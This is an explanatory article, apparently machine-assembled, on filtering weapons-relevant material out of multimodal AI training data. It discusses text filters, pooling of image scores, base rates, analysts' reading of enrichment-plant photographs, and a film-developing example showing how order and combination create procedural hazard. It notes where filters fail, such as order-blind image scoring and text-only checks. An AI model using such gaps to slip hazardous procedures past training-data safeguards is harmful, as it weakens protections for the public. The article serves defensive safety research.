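# Why weapons-relevant hazard in images depends on sequence and context rather than single pictures

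## What does a training-data filter look at when it judges an image?

Training-data filtering means removing unwanted material from the text, images and video that an AI model will learn from. Developers have long filtered out spam, duplicates and pornography, and more recently some have tried to remove material that could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. There is now decent evidence that this works for text, but much less for images and video. Part of the difficulty is that the danger is usually a *procedural hazard*, meaning that the material teaches someone to carry out a harmful process rather than just showing an object used in it, such as a centrifuge. Forty photographs from a manual, in order and with the settings printed under each, could teach a process even if no single photograph would worry anyone.

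### Why filter before training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of making a model, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a short word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of material. A *vision-language model*, which takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text, receives pictures as tokens too. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), the technical report on a recent model of this kind, gives an average of about 438 tokens per image and a total of 15.2 trillion tokens for pretraining. No team of reviewers could read that much, so software has to filter it.

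If developers leave dangerous material in the training data and train the finished model to refuse, the model still has the knowledge. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods for making a model "unlearn" something afterwards often leave part of it behind or damage other abilities. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and train further. Later users can't reactivate a capability the model never acquired, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences available for such models.

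Filtering is expensive, makes errors and can harm the quality of the dataset, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Much of the relevant material is also *dual-use*, or useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. A virology paper, for example, may help a vaccine developer far more often than it helps anyone else. OpenAI's more basic objection, in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), was that most effective safety measures come after pretraining, because filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context. That view of filtering now looks too pessimistic for weapons-related text.

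### Two filters for text

A typical filter scores each item, most often between 0 and 1, and deletes those that score above a threshold the developer picks. A lower threshold deletes more items, including harmless ones.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues give the fullest public account of such a filter in *Deep Ignorance* (ICLR 2026, first posted August 2025). They wanted a language model that knew little about topics bordering on biological weapons. As a safe stand-in for the dangerous knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons work but not itself hazardous. They also used the scientific papers that WMDP-Bio's makers had sorted into "proxy" papers and general biology.

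Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a large language model extracted from the proxy papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training set. This check clears more than 90% of documents and takes almost no compute. The rest go to ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. The filter deletes any document that scores above the threshold.

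The team set that threshold very low, at 0.0105, because they preferred deleting too much to missing something. In the last phase of training, where the data included many scientific papers, this removed 4.96% of documents, compared with 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5. The whole pipeline added at most 0.83% to the computation needed for training. A cruder "strong" version skips the classifier and deletes every document with two or more listed terms, which removes 8.42% of the main pretraining set.

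O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. They discarded the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43% and one filtered model scored 34%, where guessing gives 25%. The filtered model's training data went through the blocklist alone in the main phase and through both filter stages in the last phase. In a harder format that doesn't show the options side by side, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered one 27%, which is close to guessing. Filtering slightly raised the average general knowledge score, from 56.1% to 57.9%, but nearly all of that gain came from one test of predicting a passage's last word, so it is safer to read the result as no loss.

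The result that drew the most attention was the filtered models' resistance to tampering. The team trained them further on about 300 million tokens of the papers it had tried to keep out, over 10,000 steps, and they still had less of this knowledge than the unfiltered model. But a filtered model could still use hazardous information well when the prompt included it. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post, the team concluded that filters removing too little are a more common worry than filters removing too much.

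Anthropic's experiment, by Chen and colleagues, covered CBRN material more broadly and found a smaller effect. A small language model scored each document, and the filter deleted those above a chosen threshold. Accuracy on questions about harmful capabilities fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would again score 25%. That drop of 2.9 points is a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point margin over chance. The *Deep Ignorance* filter removed about half of the margin on its multiple-choice questions. The models and questions differ too much to compare the two results properly, but both groups measured a drop in the targeted knowledge without a clear loss elsewhere.

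Both filters judged whole text documents, not images. O'Brien and colleagues list their use of text-only models as one of their study's limitations.

### Units, pooling and error rates

A filter's *unit of judgement* is the amount of material it reads before deciding, and its *unit of removal* is the amount it then deletes. The two are the same in most text filters, but when a document contains pictures, the unit of removal can be smaller or larger than the unit of judgement. An *image-level classifier* scores each picture without using the pictures or text around it. A *document-level* or *video-level judgement* is a single decision about the whole document or video, based on its images, text and order.

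A filter that has scored the parts but must decide about the whole needs some way to combine the scores, and this is called *pooling*. Suppose, harmlessly, that a developer wants to remove instructions for folding a paper crane. A web page has three photographs, and an image-level classifier scores them for how strongly they suggest a crane:

| Photograph | Score |
|---|---|
| Flat square of paper | 0.1 |
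| Paper with a few folds | 0.2 |
| Finished crane | 0.9 |

The highest score is 0.9 and the average is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, pooling by the highest score deletes the page and pooling by the average keeps it. Both rules are *order-blind*, meaning that shuffling the photographs doesn't change the result. A page with only the photograph of the finished crane scores 0.9 under both rules, so both delete it, even though it doesn't show how to fold one.

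Text filters already pool scores. ModernBERT can take in only 8,192 tokens at once, so O'Brien and colleagues split longer documents into chunks and deleted the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. Pooling by the highest score in this way works when one passage is enough by itself to justify removing the document.

Three rates describe how well a filter works. *Recall* is the share of hazardous items that it catches. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are hazardous, and it depends heavily on how rare the hazard is. If 1,000 of a million documents are hazardous, a filter with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate catches 980 of them but also flags 49,950 harmless ones, so its precision is under 2%.

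The choice of test material matters just as much. On one of its test sets, the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist had a recall of 98%, a precision of 44% and an overall accuracy of 55%, which together imply a false-positive rate of about 69%. The rate was that high because the harmless items in the test were mostly hard cases, including general biology papers and web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. In the pretraining data, the blocklist flagged only 8.4% of documents.

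Chen and colleagues' best classifier on artificial test documents, a large model working from written instructions, reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.96. But when they added it as a second step to the real filter, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. An image classifier's high accuracy in testing may likewise be a poor guide to how well it filters real training data.

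### The forms in which pictures reach a model

What a filter can look at depends on what earlier processing has left for it. Visual data come in three main forms.

The simplest input a filter judges is a single image with a caption. In LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of such pairs, captions average only 27 tokens, according to *2.5 Years in Class* (2025). The pair leaves out the page the picture came from, the neighbouring pictures and any sign that the picture was, say, step four of nine. Sometimes the original caption is replaced as well. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using another model to write fuller captions from the image and its original text. Single-image data of this sort are the largest category in the *Youtu-VL 2.0* multimodal corpus, at 650 billion of 1.7 trillion tokens.

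An image-level classifier is the natural tool for judging an isolated picture. *MONET* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, is a typical example. Its builders ran several detectors for sexual content on each image and deleted the image if any detector flagged it, accepting some false positives to miss fewer sexual images. That step removed 1.19 million images and left 118.6 million. This approach is reasonable for nudity because nudity is visible in the picture.

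An *interleaved document* keeps images and text in the order they had on the original page. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey, lists tutorials, which contain procedures, among the usual sources. In *OBELICS* (2023), an early public dataset of these documents, the average document has 2.5 images and 816 tokens of text. Books provide much longer documents. The Qwen developers joined consecutive pages in order into sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, so a model can receive an entire illustrated manual as one training example.

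The filters on these documents mostly use less context than the model will get. The *OBELICS* team ran an image-level classifier for pornography and deleted the entire document if one image failed. The builders of *Multimodal C4* (2023) also judged image by image, but deleted only the offending image. So the unit of judgement was the same and the unit of removal was not. (A filter can also delete single tokens, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).)

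The newer cleaning process in *Youtu-VL 2.0* has five stages. The stage that filters sexual or violent content checks only the text, and it runs before any stage opens an image. A later stage compares each image with the 350 characters on either side of it, but only for relevance, and drops the image if random text would match it better. The last stage scores whole documents for quality, but documents with more than 16 images or about 8,000 tokens skip the scoring and fall under a separate policy. None of the five stages checks whether an image and its text are dangerous in combination.

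Video, the third form, goes through the most cutting. *2.5 Years in Class* describes a pipeline that transcribes the speech in online lessons, splits the video into clips of 10 to 20 seconds, and keeps a frame only when it differs clearly from the last one kept. It then combines the frames, on-screen text and transcript in time order. This preserves the sequence and the teacher's words but loses the movement between frames, and a long wait in front of an unchanging scene can shrink to one picture. The pipeline also turned 75,000 videos, with an average length of 18 minutes, into 610,000 training examples, or about eight per video, so a filter that reads one whole example still covers only part of a lesson. The check for pornographic or illegal content came earlier and used the title, description and comments.

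Other video datasets keep less. Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026), in *LAION-BVD*, cut videos into clips averaging 11 seconds and had a model describe each in 20 words or fewer. They also extracted 300 million single frames with a caption for each, which loses the order completely. They added no safety filter when collecting the videos, reasoning that YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion already moderate what they host. By contrast, the Qwen developers put a written timestamp before each group of frames, so their model learns when things happen as well as in what order.

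Leading companies disclose little about how they filter pictures for weapons content. In the *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI said its training-data filters target CBRN content in general, but for image-generation data it mentioned only explicit material. Two years later, the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that reduce "harmful or sensitive content" in training data and gives sexual material as the example. The card does cover biological risk, but in a policy that a monitoring model enforces on users' input and output images.

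## Why is a picture of laboratory or nuclear equipment almost always harmless?

Unlike nudity, weapons knowledge usually can't be seen in a single picture. A photograph of a centrifuge shows roughly what the machine looks like, but not how to build or run it. Such photographs are common, and nearly all the documents that contain one are harmless. Exceptions include a few kinds of image from which a viewer can learn a process without other material.

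### What a picture can convey

A picture can show that an object exists, what state or scale a programme has reached, or how to do something. For example, a photograph of an oven shows only that the oven exists. A photograph of a factory floor with forty ovens, ten of them not yet plugged in, shows a large bakery that is about to grow. Neither picture shows how to bake a loaf, as a photograph of a recipe card could.

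A photograph of laboratory or nuclear equipment is usually harmless because it doesn't show how to build or use the equipment. The important parts of a centrifuge sit inside a closed housing, and a photograph doesn't show its speed or what the operator did beforehand. A glovebox, which is a sealed cabinet with gloves fitted into one wall, looks much the same whether the person using it is assembling a battery or handling plutonium. The label on a reagent bottle names a chemical but doesn't give the amount to use or the next step.

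Most of these pictures come from ordinary places. Hospitals and blood banks use centrifuges to separate blood, and dairies use them to separate cream from milk. Battery researchers and drug manufacturers use gloveboxes to keep out air or germs. Most school chemistry rooms have a shelf of reagent bottles. All this equipment appears in textbooks, safety training, company brochures, sales catalogues and stock-photo collections. News reports also show the much rarer centrifuges that enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the kind of uranium atom that reactors and bombs use.

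### How likely is a document with a centrifuge in it to be hazardous?

A harmless picture could still be a useful warning sign. If weapons manuals often contain pictures of centrifuges, a developer might delete every document with such a picture because of what else it probably contains. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how well that would work. Write H for "the document is hazardous" and C for "the document contains a picture of a centrifuge". Then:

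P(H | C) = P(C | H) × P(H) / [P(C | H) × P(H) + P(C | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H | C) is the probability that a document is hazardous given that it contains the picture. P(H) is the *base rate*, the share of all documents that are hazardous.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that 1 document in 100,000 is hazardous, and that 30% of hazardous documents and 0.2% of harmless ones contain a picture of a centrifuge. In a collection of 100 million documents, 1,000 are hazardous, and 300 of those have the picture. About 200,000 harmless documents have it too. So a document with the picture has about a 0.15% chance of being hazardous (300 in 200,300).

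The picture is evidence of hazard, since it is 150 times as common in hazardous documents as in harmless ones. But hazardous documents are so rare that a document with the picture is still unlikely to be hazardous. By deleting every document with such a picture, the developer would remove about 667 harmless documents for every hazardous one and still miss the 700 hazardous documents without one.

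The answer depends heavily on the base rate. With the other two numbers unchanged, it moves like this:

| Base rate of hazardous documents | Probability that a document with the picture is hazardous |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% |
| 1 in 100 | 60% |

About 1 in 150 documents would have to be hazardous to begin with for the picture to make a given document more likely hazardous than not.

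A more precise detector would help, though not enough. Suppose it ignored blood centrifuges and flagged only uranium-enrichment centrifuges, and that this cut the share of harmless documents with a flagged picture a hundredfold, to 0.002%. If 30% of hazardous documents still had a flagged picture, which is generous, the probability that a flagged document is hazardous would rise to 13% at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Most flagged documents would still be harmless, and many of those would be news reports and arms-control research.

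The developer could also raise the base rate by looking only at documents that a text filter has already flagged. The bottom row of the table would not apply to that group, because its harmless documents would mostly be about nuclear or laboratory subjects and so would more often contain a picture of a centrifuge. If 10% of them had one, the picture would be only three times as common in hazardous documents, and at a base rate of 1 in 100 the probability would be 3%, not 60%.

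### What analysts learned from official photographs

Photographs of uranium enrichment plants are a harder test, because they show equipment that can make bomb material and because specialists study the photographs closely. Specialists have learned a good deal about the Iranian and North Korean programmes this way, but much less that would help anyone copy the machines.

The US intelligence agencies' 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear programme relied partly on pictures that reporters had taken on government tours, according to HeraldNet's *U.S. intelligence reports relying more on open sources*. A State Department spokesman derided the first tour, in March 2005, as a "staged media tour". A senior intelligence official later said the photographs had replaced long arguments about the size of the pipes with data. But Mark Lowenthal, a former assistant director at the CIA, doubted that the photographs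 alone had made a critical difference. If a photograph in 2005 had conflicted with other intelligence, he said, analysts would have assumed it was a deception and come to believe it only as they collected more.

Analysts also study the people and objects around the machines. When pictures appeared in 2008 of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad touring Iran's Natanz plant, readers of the blog Arms Control Wonk discussed them at length, and one analyst called them "intel to die for". Most comments were about the parts on display, but another expert noticed an Iranian flag on the table and took it as a boast that Iran had made the parts itself. In the blog's *More on the Ahmadinejad Visit to Natanz* (2008), Jeffrey Lewis tried to identify the tour guide, a tall, bald man without a badge who seemed to have shown the previous president around too. Lewis suspected that he was the construction manager,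 but said this was only a guess.

North Korea published its first photographs of a centrifuge plant, only five of them, in September 2024. *First Look at North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024), from 38 North, a website that analyses the country, used them to estimate the number of centrifuges. About 70 were visible in each row, and four rows made a section of about 280. One photograph showed three sections, and another, taken from the same platform in the opposite direction, showed three more, for an estimated 1,680 in the hall. A second room probably brought the total to over 2,000. The first photograph alone would have given half the count for the hall, and the analysts could combine the two only because the same support columns seemed to appear in both.

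The photographs were less helpful for other questions. 38 North could not tell from them whether all the machines worked, and thought the larger room might be at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex. NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) reported that other analysts combined the photographs with satellite imagery and concluded that the plant was probably at Kangson, near the capital.

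Specialists also disagreed about what kind of machine they were looking at. 38 North's first analysis described a more advanced design than the one the American scientist Siegfried Hecker saw at Yongbyon in 2010. In 38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea’s Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024), Hecker and Robert Carlin also saw differences but expected only a modest gain in capacity. VERTIC, a London group that studies arms verification, found that the outside of the machines was consistent with Hecker's 2010 description but noted that the inside might have changed. Carlin and Hecker added that nobody had independently confirmed the design of even the older centrifuges, and that if their own assumption about it was wrong, estimates of the country's capacity would be too high by a factor of four.

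Even so, the pictures improved the estimates. VERTIC says in *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* that the photographs provided an unprecedented amount of public information about the country's capacity. The group had earlier calculated that North Korea could have produced from 280 kilograms to 2.1 tonnes of highly enriched uranium by the end of 2023. After studying the photographs, it raised its figure for how densely the newer halls were packed and kept only one set of its earlier scenarios. Its new estimate was up to 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes by the end of 2025. Two more years of production explain part of the increase, but the range is also much narrower.

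The same thing happened with another plant in June 2026, when state media showed Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges without disclosing where he was. Five days after the visit, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said the interior was consistent with a new building at Yongbyon, according to *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026). The agency has had no inspectors in the country since 2009. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA exposes secret new Pyonyang's uranium plant built to boost warheads*, it identified the building by comparing the photographs with satellite images taken during construction, and judged that up to 28 cascades, or groups of connected centrifuges, could fit inside. It could not confirm the number of centrifuges or how well they performed (Financial News, 2026).

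Outside experts accepted the count of 28 cascades but disagreed about their size. 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) cites one expert who estimated some 4,600 centrifuges, or roughly 164 per cascade. VERTIC's estimate, in Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*, was about 9,184, or roughly 328 per cascade.

An error of that size matters much less for learning about a programme than for copying it. A diplomat can use an estimate of North Korea's capacity that is wrong by a factor of two, but an engineer can't use a machine part with that much error. The engineer would also need to know what is inside the housing, which the specialists had to guess. The analysts also relied mostly on what they already knew, including Hecker's memory of the 2010 visit and years of satellite images. Some of their articles contain more engineering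 detail than the photographs, so a filter that passes the pictures should still check the text beside them.

The Iranian pictures come closer to being hazardous because they showed separate parts and let analysts determine measurements. They didn't show how to make the parts, but photographs of a disassembled machine still deserve more suspicion than photographs of rows of closed machines.

North Korea's own censors may take a similar view. The photographs from June 2026 showed the centrifuges openly, but in one picture of a meeting room, a graphic of a cone-shaped object was blurred, according to an Associated Press report in NPR's *North Korea unveils a new plant to produce fuel for nuclear weapons* (2026). It wasn't clear whether the graphic showed a warhead. The blur may have been for show, or the censors may have thought a diagram could reveal more than a hall full of machines.

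### When one image is enough

Some single images contain a lot of technical information. An engineering drawing with dimensions gives the exact shape and size of a part. A scanned page of a written laboratory procedure can contain an entire process, and so can an infographic that shows every step.

One way to defend the general claim is to treat these images as sequences or combinations compressed into one frame, so that the danger still comes from putting together pieces that are harmless separately. A photographed recipe card, like a cooking video, gives the ingredients, the quantities and the order of the steps. If someone cut the photograph into strips with one line of the recipe on each, no single strip would teach anyone to bake. An engineering drawing combines an outline with a set of measurements, and without the measurements it is only a picture of a part. Even with them, it specifies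 what to make but often leaves out how to make it.

This is convincing for protocol pages and infographics, but weaker for an object whose visible shape is the whole secret, such as a luggage key. The US Transportation Security Administration has master keys for the suitcase locks it approves, and in November 2014 the Washington Post published a photograph of the full set. The picture spread online the following year. The security writer Bruce Schneier pointed out in *TSA Master Keys* (2015) that a photograph is all anyone needs to copy a key, because the pattern of the teeth is what opens the lock. The Washington Times (2015) reported that people soon made digital blueprints from the picture and that 3D-printed plastic copies opened real locks.

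That photograph of a key contained no steps or quantities, but keys are unusual. Everything important about a key is on the outside, and any hardware shop knows how to cut one. Neither is true of a uranium centrifuge. This is a better defence than calling the key's teeth a "combination" of different heights, because every picture is a combination in that sense and the defence would be meaningless.

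The outside of a weapon can still reveal something about its design. The United States kept the exact shapes of its first two atomic bombs secret until 1960. One picture in Wellerstein's *Photographs related to Restricted Data* shows the Nagasaki bomb under a cloak as a crew prepared to load it, after Hiroshima had already been destroyed. According to a passage linked in the comments on Wellerstein's *Installing the Bomb* (2012), the shapes were secret because they hinted at the type of design inside. One ordinary photograph could have been valuable to a rival who didn't yet know which approach had worked.

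However, it would have been only a hint about which direction to take, far from instructions. The government had released the basic principles of both designs by 1951, and a 1960 news report that Wellerstein quotes describes the later objections to releasing the photographs as mostly about propaganda. The researcher John Coster-Mullen eventually worked out fairly exact measurements for the bombs by putting cameras inside surviving casings and combining what he found with archival records.

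How much a viewer can learn from a picture depends partly on what they already know. An expert who is missing one fact might find it in a photograph that would be useless to a beginner. US arms-export rules list photographs among the forms that controlled technical data can take. "Almost always harmless" therefore describes the typical picture and the typical viewer, and doesn't justify letting every image through.

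For a developer, it also makes little practical difference whether an infographic counts as a sequence, because it is still one image file. The filter needs to read the words and numbers inside the picture. A classifier that only recognises equipment would tend to rank these images backwards, scoring a hall of centrifuges high and a scanned protocol low, because the protocol looks like any other page of print. A check that reads only a document's text, like the one in *Youtu-VL 2.0*, would also miss the protocol if its words existed only in the image.

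## How do order, quantity and combination turn harmless pictures into instructions?

Most illustrated instructions spread their content over many pictures, and whether anyone can follow them depends on how the pictures relate to one another. Developing black-and-white film, a harmless example, involves several liquids that look alike in a photograph, a fixed order, exact times and some handwork that beginners have to practise.

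### Eight photographs and a table

Suppose a web page explains how to develop a roll of film. It has eight captioned photographs and, at the bottom, a table listing each liquid's dilution and time. The figures below come from two documents by the film manufacturer Ilford. *First Film Processing* gives the figures for the developer and stop bath for one particular film, and *Film processing chart* (2017) gives those for the fixer and the wash. A dilution of 1+4 means one part concentrate to four parts water.

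| Photograph | Caption | Dilution and time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hands winding film onto a spiral | Load the film in total darkness | |
| 2. Spiral inside a black tank | Close the lid | |
| 3. Liquid going into the tank | Pour in the developer | 1+4, 12 minutes at 20°C |
| 4. Hands turning the tank over | Invert the tank every minute | |
| 5. Liquid going into the tank | Pour in the stop bath | 1+19, 10 seconds |
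| 6. Liquid going into the tank | Pour in the fixer | 1+4, 2–5 minutes |
| 7. Tank under a running tap | Wash | 5–10 minutes |
| 8. Film hanging from a clip | Dry | |

Exposed film carries an invisible image. CUNY's *Film processing (Developing film)* explains that the developer makes this image visible, the stop bath halts development, and the fixer removes the unexposed silver. The tank has to stay closed until fixing is complete. In this example, the reader's ability to develop a film stands in for the hazard. No single photograph gives the reader that ability, and photographs 3, 5 and 6 are nearly identical, so an image-level classifier would give all three about the same score.

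If the photographs and the rows of the table are shuffled, the reader still has every chemical, dilution and time, but doesn't know which liquid goes in first. Eight photographs have 40,320 possible orders, but common sense rules out most of them, such as any that dry the film before wetting it. Only the order of the three chemicals is really in doubt, which leaves six possibilities. If the fixer goes first, it dissolves the light-sensitive silver before the developer can turn any of it into a picture, and the film comes out blank. But with only six orders to try, and the names "stop bath" and "fixer" as strong hints, a persistent reader willing to waste a few rolls would find the right one.

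If the order is intact but the table is gone, the reader has to guess the quantities, and some guesses matter much more than others. CSUN's *Film Processing Guide*, a university handout, gives development times from 5 to 15 minutes, depending on the film and the temperature. A guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would make the picture much too faint or too dark. Fixing time can be less exact. The handout says to fix for twice as long as the film takes to turn clear, so a reader who knows what to look for can sometimes do without a number from the table.

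How much a reader loses when one step is missing depends on the step. Ilford's *FPC Manual* lists six main steps (development, stop bath, fixing, washing, a rinse in wetting agent, and drying) and notes that some systems leave out the stop bath and the wetting agent. CUNY's students use tap water as their stop bath. So a reader who never sees photograph 5 loses very little, and one who never sees photograph 8 loses nothing, because anyone would know to hang up wet film. But the film needs developer to form a picture and fixer to make it last.

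Deleting only the captions leaves the instructions mostly usable. The three pouring photographs now look alike, but they are in the same order as the rows of the table, so the reader can match the first to the developer, the second to the stop bath and the third to the fixer. If the order were lost too, the reader couldn't tell which photograph goes with which chemical. The caption on photograph 1 is harder to do without. The photographer needed light to take that picture, so without its caption it suggests loading the film in a lit room, which would ruin the film.

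### Four ways the parts can relate to the hazard

These removals have such different effects because the parts of a document can contribute to a hazard in at least four ways. In the formulas, *x*ᵢ is 1 if part *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and *w*ᵢ is how much that part contributes.

| Relation | Hazard | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … | Separate tips for sharper photographs, each useful alone |
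| Threshold | Present if at least *k* parts are present | Development times at several temperatures, enough of which let a reader estimate the rest |
| Conjunctive | *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ | Developer and fixer, both necessary |
| Order-dependent | Present only if the parts come in the right order | Developer before fixer |

38 North counted centrifuges in a North Korean hall from two photographs, each of which would have been informative without the other. Instructions, by contrast, mostly work only when all the steps are present and in the right order. They also include some advice about doing the job well, and each piece of that advice helps without the rest.

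Laboratory safety rules also have to account for combinations, because checking each material separately would miss hazards that come from mixing them. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) explain how to choose a safe task for beginners. They would reject any protocol whose individually harmless materials become hazardous when mixed, even if the protocol never calls for mixing them.

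Adding up scores works well for additive and threshold hazards. It can also detect a conjunction if there is only one procedure to look for, by giving each of the six necessary parts a score of 1 and flagging any document that reaches 6. It fails when the hazard depends on order, because the total is the same whatever order the pictures are in.

### Why a procedure breaks easily and why readers can often repair it

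Suppose a procedure has six necessary steps, and each has a 90% chance of surviving problems such as a filter, a dead image link or a bad scan. If the losses are independent, the chance that all six survive is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so nearly half the copies would lack a necessary step.

| Chance that each step survives | Chance that all six survive |
|---|---|
| 99% | 94% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 70% | 12% |
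| 50% | 1.6% |

By this calculation, a developer who filters out only some of the pictures could still ruin most of the instructions, provided readers can't fill in the missing steps. Losing a step doesn't matter if it is common knowledge or easy to find. Everyone knows to dry wet film, and Ilford publishes its development times. If readers could find four of the six steps elsewhere, only the other two would have to survive, and the chance of that is 81%.

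Copies of a procedure cause the same problem, because one copy can supply steps missing from another. Suppose three websites carry the same six-step procedure, and each site has an independent 10% chance of losing any given step. The chance that a given step is missing from all three is 0.1%, so the chance that each of the six steps survives on at least one site is 99.4%. A person would have to find and compare the three pages, but a model may receive all three in its training data.

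The developer would do better to remove the same hard-to-replace step from every copy than to remove random steps from each. For film, that might be the dilution and timing of the developing solution, if nobody else published them. It certainly wouldn't be the stop bath, although its acid label probably makes it the most alarming item in the darkroom.

### Why no sum of scores can tell which parts belong together

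Conjunction is about whether all the parts are present, while association is about which part goes with which. Adding up scores fails for association, however good the scores are.

Picture A shows a bottle of developer, B a timer set to 12 minutes, C a bottle of stop bath, and D a timer set to 10 seconds. A page with A and B gives a correct instruction, and so does a page with C and D. If the timers are swapped, both instructions are wrong, because 10 seconds in the developer would leave almost no image and the stop bath needs only 10 seconds.

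Suppose a filter gives each picture a score *s*, adds up the scores on the page and deletes the page if the total is above a threshold *t*. To delete the two correct pages, it needs:

*s*(A) + *s*(B) > *t* and *s*(C) + *s*(D) > *t*

To keep the two wrong ones, it needs:

*s*(A) + *s*(D) ≤ *t* and *s*(C) + *s*(B) ≤ *t*

Adding the first pair of conditions gives *s*(A) + *s*(B) + *s*(C) + *s*(D) > 2*t*. Adding the second pair gives *s*(A) + *s*(B) + *s*(C) + *s*(D) ≤ 2*t*. These two inequalities contradict each other, so no choice of scores and threshold satisfies all four conditions. A more accurate image-level classifier wouldn't help, because the proof holds for any scores.

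The other common kinds of pooling fail as well. Every page has two pictures, so the average is half the sum and the same proof applies. A filter that pools by the highest score deletes the page with A and B only if A or B scores above the threshold. A is also on one of the wrong pages and B is on the other, so the filter deletes at least one wrong page too. Some filters treat the scores as probabilities and calculate the chance that at least one picture is hazardous. Taking logarithms turns that rule into a sum, so the proof applies to it too.

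A filter could still catch dangerous combinations by giving every picture its own code number and checking the total against a list of dangerous totals, instead of against one threshold. But someone would have to judge the combinations to write that list, which is the work that image-by-image scoring was supposed to avoid.

The proof also doesn't show how often this matters. Few people publish pages that pair a bottle with the wrong time, and if such pages are rare enough, a sum might work fairly well on real data. Association matters more when the same pictures and numbers appear in many documents and only some pairings are hazardous.

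Information theory calls this *synergy*, which *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) defines as information that the whole provides and no single part does. Information theory measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The standard example of synergy is XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Either input alone provides 0 bits about the result, and the two together provide 1 bit.

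The four film pages have exactly this structure. Call the bottle on the page X₁, the timer X₂, and whether the instruction is correct Y. If the four pages are equally common, then:

I(X₁ ; Y) = 0, I(X₂ ; Y) = 0, and I(X₁, X₂ ; Y) = 1 bit

Someone who sees only the developer bottle has a 50% chance of judging the page correctly. The same is true of each of the other three pictures, so an image-level classifier has nothing to learn.

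Conjunction is a milder case. *Hierarchical Quantification of Synergy in Channels* (2015) shows that most of the information about an AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, comes from the inputs separately. Suppose a procedure has two necessary steps and each is present in half of all documents, independently. Checking for both steps settles whether the procedure is complete, which gives 0.81 bits of information. Checking for only one gives 0.31 bits. This is why a picture of a centrifuge is some evidence of a hazardous document, though weak.

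*Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) applies the idea to combinations of media, such as pictures with text, and distinguishes synergy from *redundancy*, where each medium supports the same conclusion, and *uniqueness*, where only one medium is informative. The film page has all three. The captions and the table both name the liquids, only the table gives the dilutions, and readers must combine a caption with its photograph to learn that the film should be wound in the dark. So a filter that deletes one medium may remove something essential or nothing, depending on what the other still contains.

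### What moving footage adds

Some of what a beginner needs to know is hard to convey in a caption or a still photograph. Photograph 4 shows someone turning the tank over. Ilford's *ILFOTEC HC Film Developer* (2025) specifies four inversions in the first 10 seconds of each minute, a firm tap on the bench to dislodge air bubbles, and draining that starts 10 seconds before the time is up. A few seconds of video would also show how briskly to turn the tank and how hard to tap it, which the photograph and the written instructions leave unclear.

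Winding the film onto the spiral is harder to learn from a page, because it is done by touch. The CSUN handout recommends practising in the light with a spare film, then being gentle when loading the real one. Footage can show how gently to handle the film and what to do if it jams. It can also show what a correct result looks like, such as how clear the film should be after fixing.

Sports experiments support the point about movement. In *Learning a Motor Skill from Video and Static Pictures*, physical education students who watched a video performed a new skill better, both immediately and later, than three groups who studied still pictures. The video group also found it less effort. *The Effect of Spatial Ability in Learning From Static and Dynamic Visualizations* reports a similar advantage for animation among six-year-olds who had to remember and carry out a sequence of play. Children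 who watched the animation could see the movement directly, whereas those with still pictures had to work it out.

Still pictures sometimes teach better than video. *Uncovering the Role of Different Instructional Designs When Learning Tactical Scenes*, a review, describes experiments in which novice footballers learned attacking drills better from a few still pictures than from an animation, reaching the same level in less time and with fewer repetitions. One explanation is that viewers can go back over still pictures and compare them, while a video keeps moving. *The effect of dynamic versus static visualizations* calls this drawback the transient information effect. The results fit together if video is better for learning how to move and stills are better for learning what goes where. None of these learners was in a laboratory, but developing film and most laboratory work involve both kinds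 of learning.

Preparing a video for training can therefore remove the information that only video carries. The frame selection in *2.5 Years in Class*, for example, might keep frames of the tank upright and upside down but lose the speed of the turn.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

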